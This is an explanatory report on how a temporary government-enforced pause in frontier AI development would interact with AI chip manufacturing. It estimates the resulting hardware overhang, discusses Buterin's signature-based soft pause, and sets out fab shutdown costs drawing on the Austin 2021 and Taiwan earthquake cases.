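# AI chip production during a pause in AI development, and the hardware overhang at restart

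## AI accelerators, a pause and the idea of a hardware overhang

A hardware overhang is computing power that builds up or sits unused during a pause in AI development and that developers can use soon after the pause ends. A pause here means a temporary, government-enforced halt to frontier AI development (work on the most capable models). Training models and manufacturing chips are separate industries, so an order to stop training need not stop chip production. If chip factories keep producing, AI companies will have far more chips when the pause ends than when it began. The worry is that the delayed progress would then happen very quickly.

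### What an accelerator is and who makes it

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor that does the arithmetic for training and running AI models, packaged with its own memory. The best-known example is Nvidia's H100, which cost about $25,000 and was the most common AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips, AMD's Instinct line and Huawei's Ascend line are also accelerators. Nvidia chips supply over 60 percent of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI progress.

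Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design accelerators, but other companies manufacture them. The supply of processor wafers, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging limits how many accelerators the designers can get.

A wafer is a thin disc of silicon on which a fab, or chip factory, builds many copies of a circuit before cutting them into dies. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes roughly 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, and nearly every accelerator designer depends on it. Capacity is slow to change. According to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, a new fab takes two to four years to build and sometimes longer, partly because of the clean rooms, where a speck of dust can ruin a chip.

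High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a vertical stack of memory dies that sits beside the processor. Running a model moves a lot of data between memory and processor, and the speed of that transfer often determines the speed of the whole chip. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States dominate production. A gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as many memory wafers to make as a gigabyte of standard working memory, so making more HBM leaves much less memory for laptops and phones. Epoch AI estimates that memory made up 63 percent of spending on accelerator components at the end of 2025, compared with 15 percent for packaging and 13 or 14 percent for the processor dies.

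Advanced packaging joins processor and memory closely enough for them to work as one accelerator. TSMC dominates here too, with a process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), which places the processor die and the memory stacks side by side on a thin silicon wiring layer, the interposer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* notes that conventional packaging cannot achieve the density of connections that modern accelerators require. Packaging lines have been quicker to add than fabs. TSMC's packaging capacity grew from around 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to around 70,000 two years later.

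The main limit on AI chip production changes from year to year. It was packaging in 2023 and again around the end of 2024, but by May 2026 CNAS counted processor wafers and memory as the tightest inputs. Wafers are tight because today's most advanced accelerators are concentrated on TSMC's 3-nanometre lines, which have run near or above their planned capacity since late 2025. TSMC also reserves capacity for steady customers such as Apple. Averaged over several generations of manufacturing process, the AI share of wafers is much smaller. Epoch AI found that the four largest AI chip designers used only about 12 percent of the world's advanced processor dies in 2025, compared with over 90 percent of its CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Phones and other products took most of the remaining dies, and AI companies cannot easily buy the wafers used for them.

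According to Epoch AI, the fab makes the processor die about 16 weeks before the finished accelerator ships, and packaging happens about 8 weeks before it ships. If a fab stopped on the first day of a pause but the packaging lines kept running, accelerators would keep arriving for about four months.

### Stock, flow and usable compute

The stock is all working accelerators in existence, and the flow is the number made per year. They are linked by simple bookkeeping:

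stock at year's end = stock at year's start + flow during the year − chips retired

Closing every factory therefore brings the flow to zero and leaves the stock where it was, apart from the machines that wear out.

AI chip stocks are usually measured in H100-equivalents rather than number of chips, because a new accelerator may do several times the work of an old one. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia's older A100 counts as about 0.32, and the H20, a cut-down Nvidia chip for the Chinese market, as about 0.15.

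H100-equivalents are calculated from chips' published specifications and ignore memory, which matters a lot when a model is answering users rather than training. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimated that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times, while 8-bit compute grew only 2.6 times. H100-equivalents are a fair guide to how much training a stock of chips could support, but they may badly understate how much more work the newest chips can do once the models exist.

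Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If chips take one quarter to go from sale to operation, about 16 million of these were running by then, and if they take two quarters, about 12 million. Epoch AI considered growth of two to three times plausible for 2026, which by extrapolation would put cumulative sales between 40 and 60 million by the end of that year.

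The distinction between chips sold and chips running matters especially during a pause. Usable compute is the part of the stock that is installed, powered and permitted to run, so new accelerators sitting in a warehouse for lack of a data centre do not add to it. Installation can be quick. CoreWeave, a company that rents out accelerators, reported that it took about three months in May 2025 and weeks by the end of that year. Power can be harder to find. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and a data centre typically needs about twice the combined draw of its chips to cover cooling and other equipment.

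A pause directly changes who is permitted to use AI chips and for what, so its effect depends heavily on whose permission it withdraws. The median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI lab and SpaceXAI together at the end of 2025. That is under two-fifths of the 16 million then operating, and it includes the chips that served ordinary users. OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between research and serving its products. A pause that stopped only frontier research would leave most of the world's accelerators running advertising systems, existing chatbots and much else. Their owners could reassign many of them on the day the pause ended, so an overhang can include chips that stayed in use throughout the pause.

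### Buterin's soft pause

To pause AI development, governments could forbid training runs above some size, forbid research into stronger models, or regulate the hardware. Regulating hardware is attractive because most of it is in a few countries. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, 72 percent of the AI compute shipped since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, so those two governments could reach about four-fifths of it.

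Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, described a pause of this kind in *d/acc* (January 2025), an essay on steering technology towards defence. He first favours liability rules, under which the users, deployers or developers of an AI system pay for the harm it does. If he became convinced that something stronger was necessary, he would want the world to be able to cut its available computing power "by ~90-99% for 1-2 years" at a critical moment. This would give people time to prepare, and he thinks a year of preparation in "wartime mode" could be worth a hundred years of complacent work.

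One way to carry out Buterin's soft pause would be to put a trusted chip in each new piece of industrial-scale AI hardware. The hardware would keep running only if it received a signature every week from each of three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. To begin the pause, the bodies would stop signing. Consumer devices would be exempt, which is one reason Buterin aims to cut available computing power by 90 to 99 percent rather than entirely. The same signatures would work for every machine, so in practice nobody could authorise one without authorising all of them. Buterin counts this as a strength because it would make it difficult to exempt armies and favoured companies.

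A 90 percent cut to the 16 million H100-equivalents operating at the end of 2025 would leave 1.6 million worldwide, slightly less than OpenAI alone was using at the time. A 99 percent cut would leave 160,000, not much more than OpenAI had at the end of 2023.

The scheme would also take years to become possible, because accelerators already in service lack this chip. If governments required it in all new hardware and the stock kept tripling every year, as it did in 2025, older machines would still make up a tenth of the stock after about two years and a hundredth after about four. Until then, cuts of 90 and 99 percent, respectively, would require governments to find and switch off older machines by other means.

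Buterin restricts the running of chips but does not address what the factories should do while the signatures stop. Under his rules, TSMC could keep producing chips for the whole two years and fill data centres with machines that could not run until signing resumed. Because the signatures are all-or-nothing, the old and new machines would come on together at that point. This feature guards against exemptions, but it also rules out a gradual restart, at least in this simple form.

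### The overhang, and what to compare it with

*Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, explains the worry with a thought experiment. A worldwide ban stops all progress in AI capabilities for five years and then ends completely, while hardware keeps improving throughout. When the ban lifts, developers can train models with much more compute than anyone had used before, and capabilities climb very fast until they rejoin their old trend. Compared with steady progress, safety researchers would have less time with each generation of leading models, and the public would have less time to get used to them. AI Impacts is sceptical that events would go this way, but this is the scenario most people have in mind when they talk about a hardware overhang.

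In that account, the overhang is the gap between what AI systems can do after the ban and what they could have done without it. In this report, the word is more useful for the compute itself, because people can agree on how many chips factories have produced and still disagree about what developers can do with them.

The stock of compute at restart can be compared with the stock before the pause or with what it would have been without a pause, and arguments about overhang often switch between the two. Suppose the stock is 1 when a two-year pause begins and had been growing 2.2 times a year, which is towards the low end of the range that Epoch AI infers from current spending. Without a pause, it would have reached 2.2 × 2.2 = 4.84. If the factories carry on as they would have done, the stock at restart is also 4.84, which is almost five times the level before the pause but no higher than the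 level without one. If all production stops on the first day, the stock stays at 1, about a fifth of what it would otherwise have been. If the factories slow down so that the stock only doubles, developers return to twice the compute they had before the pause and about 41 percent of what they would have had without it.

The chip stock before the pause is the right baseline for questions about how fast AI could advance at restart. Developers stop with models suited to a stock of 1, and the growth in the stock since then is the room they have for a sudden increase. To assess whether AI ends up ahead of or behind where it would have been, the right comparison is with the stock that would exist without a pause. AI may be two years behind its old path and still advance faster than it ever has. A pause does not by itself lead to more chips than there would have been without it, since that would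 require somebody to build more of them because of the pause.

A soft pause produces a still larger jump at restart. With a 90 percent cut, usable compute falls to 0.1 times the pre-pause level and could then rise to 4.84 times the pre-pause level on the day the signatures resume, an increase by a factor of about 48. That figure is easy to misuse, because a factor of ten in it comes only from developers regaining the use of machines they already had.

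### Three options for the factories

The simplest option is to keep producing accelerators and decide whether to store the new chips, install them in data centres that are switched off, or put them to whatever uses the pause still permits. Governments could instead have the factories stop production but remain able to restart. The stock of accelerators would then stay near its level at the start of the pause, and somebody would have to pay for engineers and machinery that bring in no revenue. Or the companies could convert their production lines to other chips, such as phone processors or ordinary memory, provided that the equipment suits the new product and enough customers want it.

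TSMC and the memory makers need not all do the same thing during a pause. The fabs already sell most of their advanced output to other industries, while the CoWoS packaging and HBM lines have few buyers outside AI. An accelerator needs a processor die, HBM and packaging, so closing the packaging lines alone would stop the supply of finished accelerators, even if the fabs and memory makers kept working. They could, however, stockpile processor dies and memory stacks to package later, and the overhang would then consist of these unpackaged parts.

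## If factories keep producing: how the stock of chips grows

The compute available at the end of a pause can come from three sources. AI developers regain the use of existing accelerators that were switched off or doing other work. Factories may have made new accelerators during the pause. Chip designers may have finished better designs, so each new accelerator does more than an old one.

Closing the factories stops production of new accelerators, but engineers at Nvidia or Google can keep designing them. Their designs reach the factories when production resumes.

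### Two years of production in numbers

Take again a stock of 1 that was growing 2.2 times a year when a two-year pause began. If growth is smooth, the stock after t years is 2.2^t, and the flow at any moment is the stock multiplied by ln 2.2, the natural logarithm of 2.2, which is 0.79. On the first day of the pause, then, the factories are producing at a yearly rate of 0.79 of the existing stock. Leaving out retirements, the stock two years later depends on what the factories do:

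- If production halts, the stock stays at 1.
- If the flow stays flat, the stock reaches 1 + 2 × 0.79 = 2.58.
- If the flow keeps growing, the stock reaches 2.2² = 4.84.

Retirements would lower all three figures a little. Epoch AI leaves them out of its totals because accelerators last several years and the latest two years of sales make up most of the stock. Retirements would matter more after a two-year halt, since every machine would be at least two years old.

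If production keeps growing, the stock grows fastest at the end of the pause. The last six months add 1.58 to the stock, as much as two years of production at a flat rate. A government that let the factories expand for one year and then closed them would face a stock of 2.2 at restart, less than half of what it would face if it never closed them.

The result also depends on what "flat" means. If production is capped at its rate on the first day of the pause, the stock grows to 2.58 times its starting size. If it is capped at the output of the year before the pause, the stock grows to only 2.09 times its starting size, because production rose sharply during that year and totalled 1 − 1/2.2 = 0.55 of the starting stock.

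The stock is currently growing faster than 2.2 times a year. Li estimated in November 2026 that compute capacity had grown 2.6 times in one year. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* found that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate, the growth rate of the stock will approach it too. Emberson's older estimate, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, was 3.3 times a year since 2022, but that period includes 2023, when quarterly additions grew roughly sixfold.

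| Yearly growth before the pause | Production halts | Flow stays flat | Flow keeps growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 times (illustrative) | 1 | 2.58 | 4.84 |
| 2.6 times (Li) | 1 | 2.91 | 6.76 |
| 3.3 times (Emberson) | 1 | 3.39 | 10.89 |

The growth rate matters little if production stays flat, but a great deal if it keeps growing. Epoch AI saw signs that growth had slowed further since 2024, but they were not statistically significant and might reflect a lull before Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Rubin sales began the following quarter (Shilov 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*), so the lull may already be over.

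A rate of 2.2 is still reasonable for the near future. In August 2026 Nvidia forecast revenue growth of about 70 percent for the next year (Martin, 2026, *What Nvidia's Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania*). Epoch AI estimates that AI chips become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year. Together, these figures give a growth rate of 1.7 × 1.3, or about 2.2. Rising memory prices could make this an overestimate, because they raise Nvidia's revenue without adding chips.

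### Separating the chips from the permission to use them

The stock would also reach 4.84 without a pause. A pause would make it larger only if a government subsidised extra production or a company stockpiled chips for the restart.

Limits on use add a jump of their own. Lifting a 90 percent cut multiplies usable compute by 10 even if no factory has made a single chip since the pause began, and production then multiplies the result again:

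usable compute after restart ÷ usable compute during the pause = (1 ÷ share left running) × growth of the stock

With a 90 percent cut, the jump is therefore 10-fold if production halts, about 26-fold if the flow stays flat and about 48-fold if it keeps growing. With a 99 percent cut, it is 100-fold, 258-fold or 484-fold. For a given production path, developers end up with the same stock after either cut, so the multiple is larger after the 99 percent cut only because they start from a lower point.

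In this example, closing the factories can thus reduce the jump by at most a factor of 4.84, however deep the cut in use. The remaining factor of 10 or 100 depends on how quickly governments allow full use again. The growth of the stock matters more for how far AI might advance after the restart, because it gives developers more computing power than they have worked with before.

### Better chips and more chips

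The flow grows because factories make more accelerators and because each accelerator does more. The *Compute Forecast* from AI 2027, a project that published a detailed scenario for the arrival of very capable AI, projected that the stock would grow by a factor of about 2.25 a year through 2027. It attributed a factor of 1.65 to growth in chip production and 1.35 to better chips.

Recent shipments of Google's TPUs illustrate both. Broadcom, which supplies them to Google, shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, roughly 65 percent more than in the previous quarter. Josh You explains in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that the compute in those shipments doubled because Broadcom had also shifted to more powerful chips. The average TPU it shipped was thus about a fifth more powerful than three months earlier.

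The effect of a production cap depends on whether it limits the number of chips, their designs, or their total computing power. Suppose that, in the shared example, the number of chips made per year had been growing 1.65 times a year and the power of each chip 1.33 times, for a combined 2.2. If a government freezes the total computing power of each year's chips, the stock after two years is 2.58. If it freezes the number of chips but lets designs improve, the stock is about 3.1. If it freezes designs but lets the number of chips grow, the stock is about 3.7. A cap written in wafers or chips is easier to check than one written in H100-equivalents, but it allows about a third more new compute.

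Design work can also add to the overhang while the factories are shut. After two years of improvement at 1.33 times a year, each new chip does 1.78 times as much computation as one made before the pause. If the production lines immediately returned to their old pace, they would add 1.40 a year to the stock instead of 0.79. This assumes the old equipment can make the new designs, but many gains depend on newer manufacturing processes, which a fab that has been idle for two years may not have installed.

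### Why a chip in a warehouse is not usable compute

Before a new accelerator can be used in a large training run, engineers have to mount it in a server with ordinary processors, connect the server to power and cooling, and network it with thousands of others. Each accelerator does part of the calculation and continually exchanges results with others, so on a slow network it is idle much of the time, waiting for results.

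Power is the largest of these needs. Epoch AI calculated in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* that all the accelerators it tracked, then equal to more than 15 million H100s, would draw over 10 gigawatts, around twice the average consumption of New York City. Cooling and other equipment would bring the total to more than 20 gigawatts.

OpenAI's figures give a rough idea of how fast this need would grow. Its data-centre power tripled in 2025 while its computing power grew about fourfold, so each unit of power delivered about a third more compute. If the world's stock grows 2.2 times a year with the same improvement in efficiency, its power needs grow 1.65 times a year. Over a two-year pause they would rise from 20 gigawatts to about 54. The increase of more than 30 gigawatts is six or seven times New York City's average consumption, and the machines that need it might not be allowed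 to run during the pause.

Epoch AI estimates that a large data centre takes one to two years to build and a very large power plant takes two to three. Some companies are much quicker, such as xAI, which built its Colossus data centre in Memphis in 122 days. But in general, for a data centre to be ready at the end of a two-year pause, its construction has to start before the pause is half over, and work on its power plant has to start by the time the pause begins. If construction stops along with AI development while the fabs keep producing, many of the new accelerators will still be uninstalled at restart and will come into use over a year or more as data centres are built.

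Developers could shorten that wait by replacing old accelerators with new ones. New chips do more computation per watt, so data centres with enough power for a stock of 1 could run a stock of at most about 1.78 if they used only the latest chips. In practice they would run less, partly because many of the newest racks need liquid cooling that older data halls lack.

Even in normal times, there is a lag between selling a chip and using it. The estimates of 16 million and 12 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025 assume lags of one and two quarters, based on CoreWeave's installation times. Nobody has measured the lag across the industry, and it may be longer than assumed. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia may count a sale when it delivers to a server maker, before any data centre receives the machine.

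Because of this gap, usable compute would keep growing for a time after production stopped. If every factory had closed at the end of 2025 while installation continued, the number of chips running would still have risen to the 20 million H100-equivalents already sold, an increase of 25 percent if the lag was one quarter and 67 percent if it was two. A government that wants usable compute to stop growing on the first day of a pause has to stop installation as well as production.

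### Stockpiles of unfinished parts

Huawei built up a large stock of unpackaged dies and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), partly through intermediaries, before US export controls took full effect. The controls prevent TSMC from making accelerators for Huawei and, since December 2024, have restricted sales of HBM to China.

Officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that Huawei had more than 2 million Ascend 910B dies made by TSMC. Gregory Allen of CSIS reported the figure in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025). The newer Ascend 910C joins two of these dies, so 2 million would make 1 million accelerators. About a quarter were failing during packaging, which would leave about 750,000.

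SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, gave higher estimates in 2025 of about 2.9 million dies and 13 million stacks of HBM, with most of the memory from Samsung. A 910C uses eight stacks, so this would be enough memory for about 1.6 million accelerators and enough dies for 1.45 million before packaging losses. The two estimates of the die stock differ by almost half, and neither comes from Huawei's own accounts. By either estimate, Huawei had enough TSMC-made dies for roughly a million accelerators after TSMC was no longer allowed to supply it. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC also makes new dies for Huawei, but foreign HBM is much harder to replace, so memory was likely to become the tighter limit as Huawei drew on its stocks.

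A pause could produce similar stockpiles worldwide if governments closed only the packaging lines. These parts would enter use more slowly than finished chips because they would still need packaging. In the shared example, two years of parts at the flat rate come to 1.58. Packaging lines running at their old pace of 0.79 a year would need two years to package them all, and longer if the fabs were sending new dies at the same time. The wait would be shorter if companies had expanded packaging capacity during the pause.

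### Who would buy chips that may not run

Factories keep producing only if somebody pays for the chips. Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended in late October 2026, with about 93 percent from data centres, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Eight quarters of data-centre sales at that level would total about $860 billion, excluding Google's and Amazon's own chips and the cost of buildings. This estimate is also cautious because Nvidia expects total revenue to rise to about $130 billion in the next quarter.

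A few companies do most of the buying. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. As of June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, their combined capital spending was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of that year. Beyond that point they have to borrow or draw on savings, and lenders will want to know how much the new machines will earn.

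How the stock of chips grows depends mostly on what the pause still permits. If governments stop only the training of more capable models, companies can use new accelerators to run existing ones, and demand for this is strong. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens, the units of text that language models read and write, was growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. In August 2026, Nvidia's customers wanted enough hardware to double its revenue in the following year, but Nvidia expected to fall roughly $100 billion short because its suppliers could not keep up. Orders could therefore fall a long way before the factories had spare capacity.

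Under this kind of pause, production might well continue without public money. Owners would install and power the new accelerators, earn revenue from them, and could move them to training once the pause ended. This is the easiest way to reach a stock of 4.84 at restart. Demand might still weaken over two years if customers were waiting for better models, or if investors had been funding future models more than present ones.

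Chipmakers would sell far fewer chips under Buterin's soft pause. If data centres can use only a tenth of their machines, a new accelerator is useful before the cut ends only if it replaces an older one and saves electricity. Buyers would also save money by waiting. If chips become 30 percent more cost-effective each year, compute that costs $1 at the start of a two-year pause will cost about 59 cents at the end. Those who buy early would also pay for storage, insurance and interest.

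Waiting to buy is also risky, because if every buyer waits, the factories will close and few chips will be available at restart. A company that had bought early could then begin large training runs while its rivals waited for supply. This gives the richest developers a reason to hold some chips, especially if they expect a short pause or think governments may end it early. But that seems unlikely to sustain sales of $430 billion a year, most of which are now to companies that expect to use what they buy within months.

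Governments could replace private buyers. At Nvidia's current prices, this would cost $860 billion over two years, compared with the roughly $53 billion that the US CHIPS Act of 2022 provided to bring chipmaking back to the United States. But Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8 percent, which means it spends about 25 cents to produce each dollar of sales. A government that paid only those production costs could keep the same factories busy for about $217 billion over the two years. It would also own the chips and could decide when to release them. But if it had paused AI because it feared rapid progress, it would be spending public money on a stock of chips that could make progress rapid after the pause. It might still do so to keep a supply chain alive, or because it expected a rival country to keep building.

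The remaining possibility is that orders collapse. When OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and others in the industry called for AI development to slow down in September 2026, analysts and hardware sellers told Martin that they had seen no effect on demand. But a binding rule can stop sales, as Nvidia found in 2025 when the US government began to require export licences for the H20. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 chips and parts that it had made or ordered and could no longer expect to sell, according to Game Industry Library (2025). The H20 was one product for one market, whereas a soft pause would put most of Nvidia's business in the same position.

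Even then, production would probably not stop at once, because Nvidia has committed to buying parts far in advance. Its supply-related commitments were $50.3 billion in late 2025, according to company commentary published by Boardroom Alpha, and Shilov put them at $390 billion a year later. Nvidia now spends about $29 billion a quarter on the goods it sells, so $390 billion would cover more than three years of sales at that rate. Some of that money secures factory capacity or pays for growth that Nvidia expects. Nvidia could try to cancel or renegotiate the rest, but suppliers with signed contracts have a reason to keep delivering.

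Nvidia has also backed its customers' projects. GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings* lists up to $105 billion of credit support for an OpenAI campus in Ohio. If a pause left that campus without income, Nvidia could lose the sales and have to cover some of the debt when its suppliers were asking to be paid.

After orders collapse, the final stock would depend on how long these contracts hold. If factories only finished the wafers already in progress, about 16 weeks of production would bring the stock to 1.24. If the contracts held for a year and suppliers kept delivering at the flat rate, it would reach 1.79.

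## If factories stand idle: shutdown, cost and restart

A data centre stops as soon as somebody cuts the power, but a fab holds months' worth of half-finished wafers, and its machines stay accurate only while staff keep them clean, under vacuum and at a steady temperature. An idle fab therefore costs its owner money throughout a pause, and new chips take months to appear after it restarts.

### From the last wafer to the last accelerator

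To shut down in an orderly way, a fab first stops feeding blank wafers into the line. The wafers already inside continue through hundreds of steps that deposit, pattern, etch and clean one layer after another. They can wait safely only at certain points. A freshly cleaned surface, for example, starts to oxidise in air, so the next layer may have to follow within hours. The fab loses very little if it lets these wafers run to the end, but stopping every machine at once ruins some of them.

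Finishing the wafers already in production takes about two months or more. At Samsung's factory in Austin, Texas, a batch of wafers could take 45 to 60 days in 2021, according to Stare Into The Lights My Pretties' *Samsung Lost More than $268 Million During Power Shutdown in Texas*, which reposts a local newspaper report. Austin makes older kinds of chip, and wafers for accelerators go through more steps and take longer.

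As a rough check, TSMC's inventory was equal to 74 days of production in the third quarter of 2025, according to AllMind AI's *Q3 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2025). By the end of June 2026 it had grown to 385.5 billion New Taiwan dollars (NT$), or about 86 days of production costs, according to TSMC's *Consolidated Financial Statements for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). Inventory includes raw materials and finished wafers, so neither figure is a true cycle time. At worst, an abrupt stop would force TSMC to scrap its entire inventory, losing about $12 billion at cost and roughly three times that in sales.

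Memory makers go through the same stages and one more, in which they stack and test the finished dies to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The stacking lines run out of work some weeks after the last memory wafers leave the fab. TSMC's packaging lines stop when they run out of either processor dies or memory stacks. Any leftovers of the other part become a stockpile, like the one Huawei built.

How many chips still ship after a shutdown depends on which stage of production governments stop. In the shared example, if they closed the packaging lines on the first day, companies would spend about 8 weeks testing and shipping what they had already assembled, and the stock would rise from 1 to 1.12. If they closed only the fabs, shipments would continue for about 16 weeks and the stock would rise to 1.24. If those 16 weeks start when the wafer is complete, letting the fabs finish the wafers they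 had started would add roughly another 60 days of output and bring the stock to 1.37.

A government could avoid most of the waste by announcing the date of the last wafer start in advance. Buyers would then try to rush in orders before that date, but would have little success while TSMC's most advanced lines were full.

### What an idle fab still needs

NXP, a Dutch maker of chips for cars and industry, sometimes idles its two Austin fabs for scheduled maintenance. Idling one safely takes about a week, and restarting it takes another two weeks. During such a stop, called a warm idle, the fab makes nothing, but most of the systems around the machines keep running.

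Fans keep pushing air through filters during a shutdown, because dust that settles then can ruin wafers once production resumes. NXP keeps its clean rooms within one degree of a set temperature. Ultrapure water, which rinses wafers between steps, has to keep circulating even when no machine is using it, because standing water picks up bacteria and traces of pipe material. Nitrogen keeps oxygen and moisture away from tools and stored wafers, and NXP considers it important enough to have a backup plan for making its own nitrogen.

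Many machines process wafers in a vacuum. Once air enters a chamber, moisture clings to the walls, and removing it may take days of pumping and heating. Lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns, are sensitive to temperature because their optics and frames expand and contract enough to matter at the scale of a chip.

Some of these systems protect people. Fabs store gases that are poisonous or catch fire on contact with air, so gas detectors and exhaust fans must run as long as the chemicals are on site. When NXP lost power in 2021, its first concern was keeping its bulk tanks of chemicals and gases stable, and its backup generators started at once for this purpose. About 20 people, the minimum crew for safety, stayed at each site around the clock. A warm idle also needs technicians to look after the machines, which number just under 1,000 in each NXP fab.

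In a full shutdown, staff drain the chemicals, purge the gas lines, let air into the vacuum chambers and switch the machines off. The owner saves most of the electricity and can let most of the technicians go, but restarting is then like fitting out a new fab with older machines.

The longest stop described here lasted about a month, so nobody can infer from these stops what condition a fab would be in after a two-year pause. Seals harden and pumps wear even in a machine that processes nothing. Idling might even do some good at first, because engineers could catch up on maintenance that, according to CNAS, TSMC has been delaying to push its 3-nanometre lines beyond their planned capacity.

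### Austin, February 2021

The best-documented long shutdown was at Samsung's fab in Austin. In February 2021 a winter storm left Texas short of electricity, and the city's power company told large users it would cut them off. Samsung suspended production on February 16. Evertiq's *Texas winter to impair global 12-Inch wafer foundry capacity* reports an estimate by the market research firm TrendForce that the shutdown would affect 1 to 2 percent of the world's capacity for making other companies' chips on 12-inch wafers, the standard size for modern fabs.

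The shutdown lasted about four weeks and affected about 71,000 wafers. Samsung lost 300 to 400 billion won, which Data Center Dynamics converts to $270 million to $360 million, or about $3,800 to $5,100 per affected wafer. According to SamMobile (2021), the fab was back at 90 percent of capacity by the end of March and at full capacity by late April. Full recovery took up to ten weeks. The fab made display drivers, image sensors and other chips on 14- to 65-nanometre processes, which are much coarser than those accelerators need.

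Han Seung-hoon, a senior vice-president in Samsung's contract chipmaking business, told investors that the company had time to prepare for the blackout and recovered sooner than it had expected, according to ChannelNews' *Texas Power and Water Outages Cost Samsung Over $347 Million*. A day or two of notice helps to protect the machines, but wafers take 45 to 60 days to make, so saving the unfinished ones takes months of notice.

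NXP had only hours to prepare after learning on February 15 that it would lose its electricity. Its gas and water supplies then fell sharply too. It shut both fabs completely and sent everyone home except the critical facilities staff. With the heating off in record cold, copper pipes froze and burst. Some of the damaged air-handling units were meant to last as long as the building, so there was no ordinary way to replace them. Workers cut them out, removed part of the roof and lowered new ones in by crane.

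Much of the damage in Austin came from losing utilities in freezing weather. A government that ordered a halt would have no reason to cut off water and power, so a planned stop should look more like NXP's three-week maintenance routine. Austin is still relevant because it shows how much checking a fab needs after losing control of conditions in its clean rooms and machines.

### Sudden stops

In 2018, a 30-minute power cut at a Samsung fab destroyed 3 percent of the global supply of NAND, the memory used for long-term storage, according to *Samsung temporarily shuts down its chip plant in Texas* (Shaik, 2021). The figure presumably refers to about a month's supply, since one fab does not hold 3 percent of a year's world output at any moment. The power cut stopped the machines mid-step and ruined the wafers inside them.

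Earthquakes in Taiwan show how much it helps a fab to keep its power. After the earthquake of April 3, 2024, TSMC recovered more than 70 percent of its fab equipment within 10 hours, and more than 80 percent in its newest fabs. DIGITIMES reports that the fabs had no power outage or structural damage, and that the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns and are among the most expensive in a fab, were undamaged. TSMC expected to make up most of the lost production within the quarter.

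A magnitude 6.4 earthquake struck Taiwan on January 21, 2025, followed by strong aftershocks. TSMC evacuated staff and stopped work at its sites in central and southern Taiwan. SemiMedia's *TSMC reports up to 20,000 wafers may be scrapped due to earthquake* (2025) reported that up to 20,000 wafers were affected. TSMC (2025) confirmed that it had scrapped some wafers but did not say how many. Normal production resumed within a few days, and the company estimated its loss after insurance at NT$5.3 billion (about $161 million), according to TrendForce's *TSMC Expects Q1 Revenue at Lower End of Guidance due to Earthquake* (2025).

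In these cases, the world's most advanced fabs recovered in days, while much older ones in Texas took weeks. The age of the process mattered less than whether the clean rooms kept their air, water and power. This favours a warm idle, with those systems left running, over a full shutdown if governments want the factories back quickly.

Insurance can greatly change the final cost of a shutdown. TSMC first recorded a loss of about NT$3 billion from the 2024 earthquake, but by mid-2026 insurance payments had turned this into a gain of about NT$4.3 billion. A government order to pause would not itself damage machinery, so ordinary property insurance would probably not cover the losses.

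### What a halt would cost TSMC

TSMC's income would stop with the last shipments, but most of its costs would continue. The table uses its accounts for the quarter that ended in June 2026 to estimate roughly what it would pay if it made nothing for a quarter and kept all its staff. Materials, electricity, maintenance and other production costs came to NT$147.8 billion, and the accounts do not divide them further. The table assumes that half of this would continue, because an idle fab still needs power and maintenance and because TSMC has promised to buy minimum quantities from some suppliers.

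| NT$ billion per quarter | Normal production | No production |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1,270.4 | 0 |
| Depreciation and amortisation | 198.5 | 198.5 |
| Staff, without profit-sharing bonus | 91.9 | 91.9 |
| Profit-sharing bonus | 36.0 | 0 |
| Materials, power and other production costs | 147.8 | 73.9 |
| Other research, sales and office costs | 34.8 | 34.8 |
| Interest on debt | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Total costs | 512.1 | 402.2 |

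TSMC's revenue would fall by 100 percent, but its costs would fall by only 21 percent. Its remaining costs would be NT$328 billion, about two-thirds of normal, if none of the materials and power costs continued, and NT$476 billion, about nine-tenths of normal, if all of them did.

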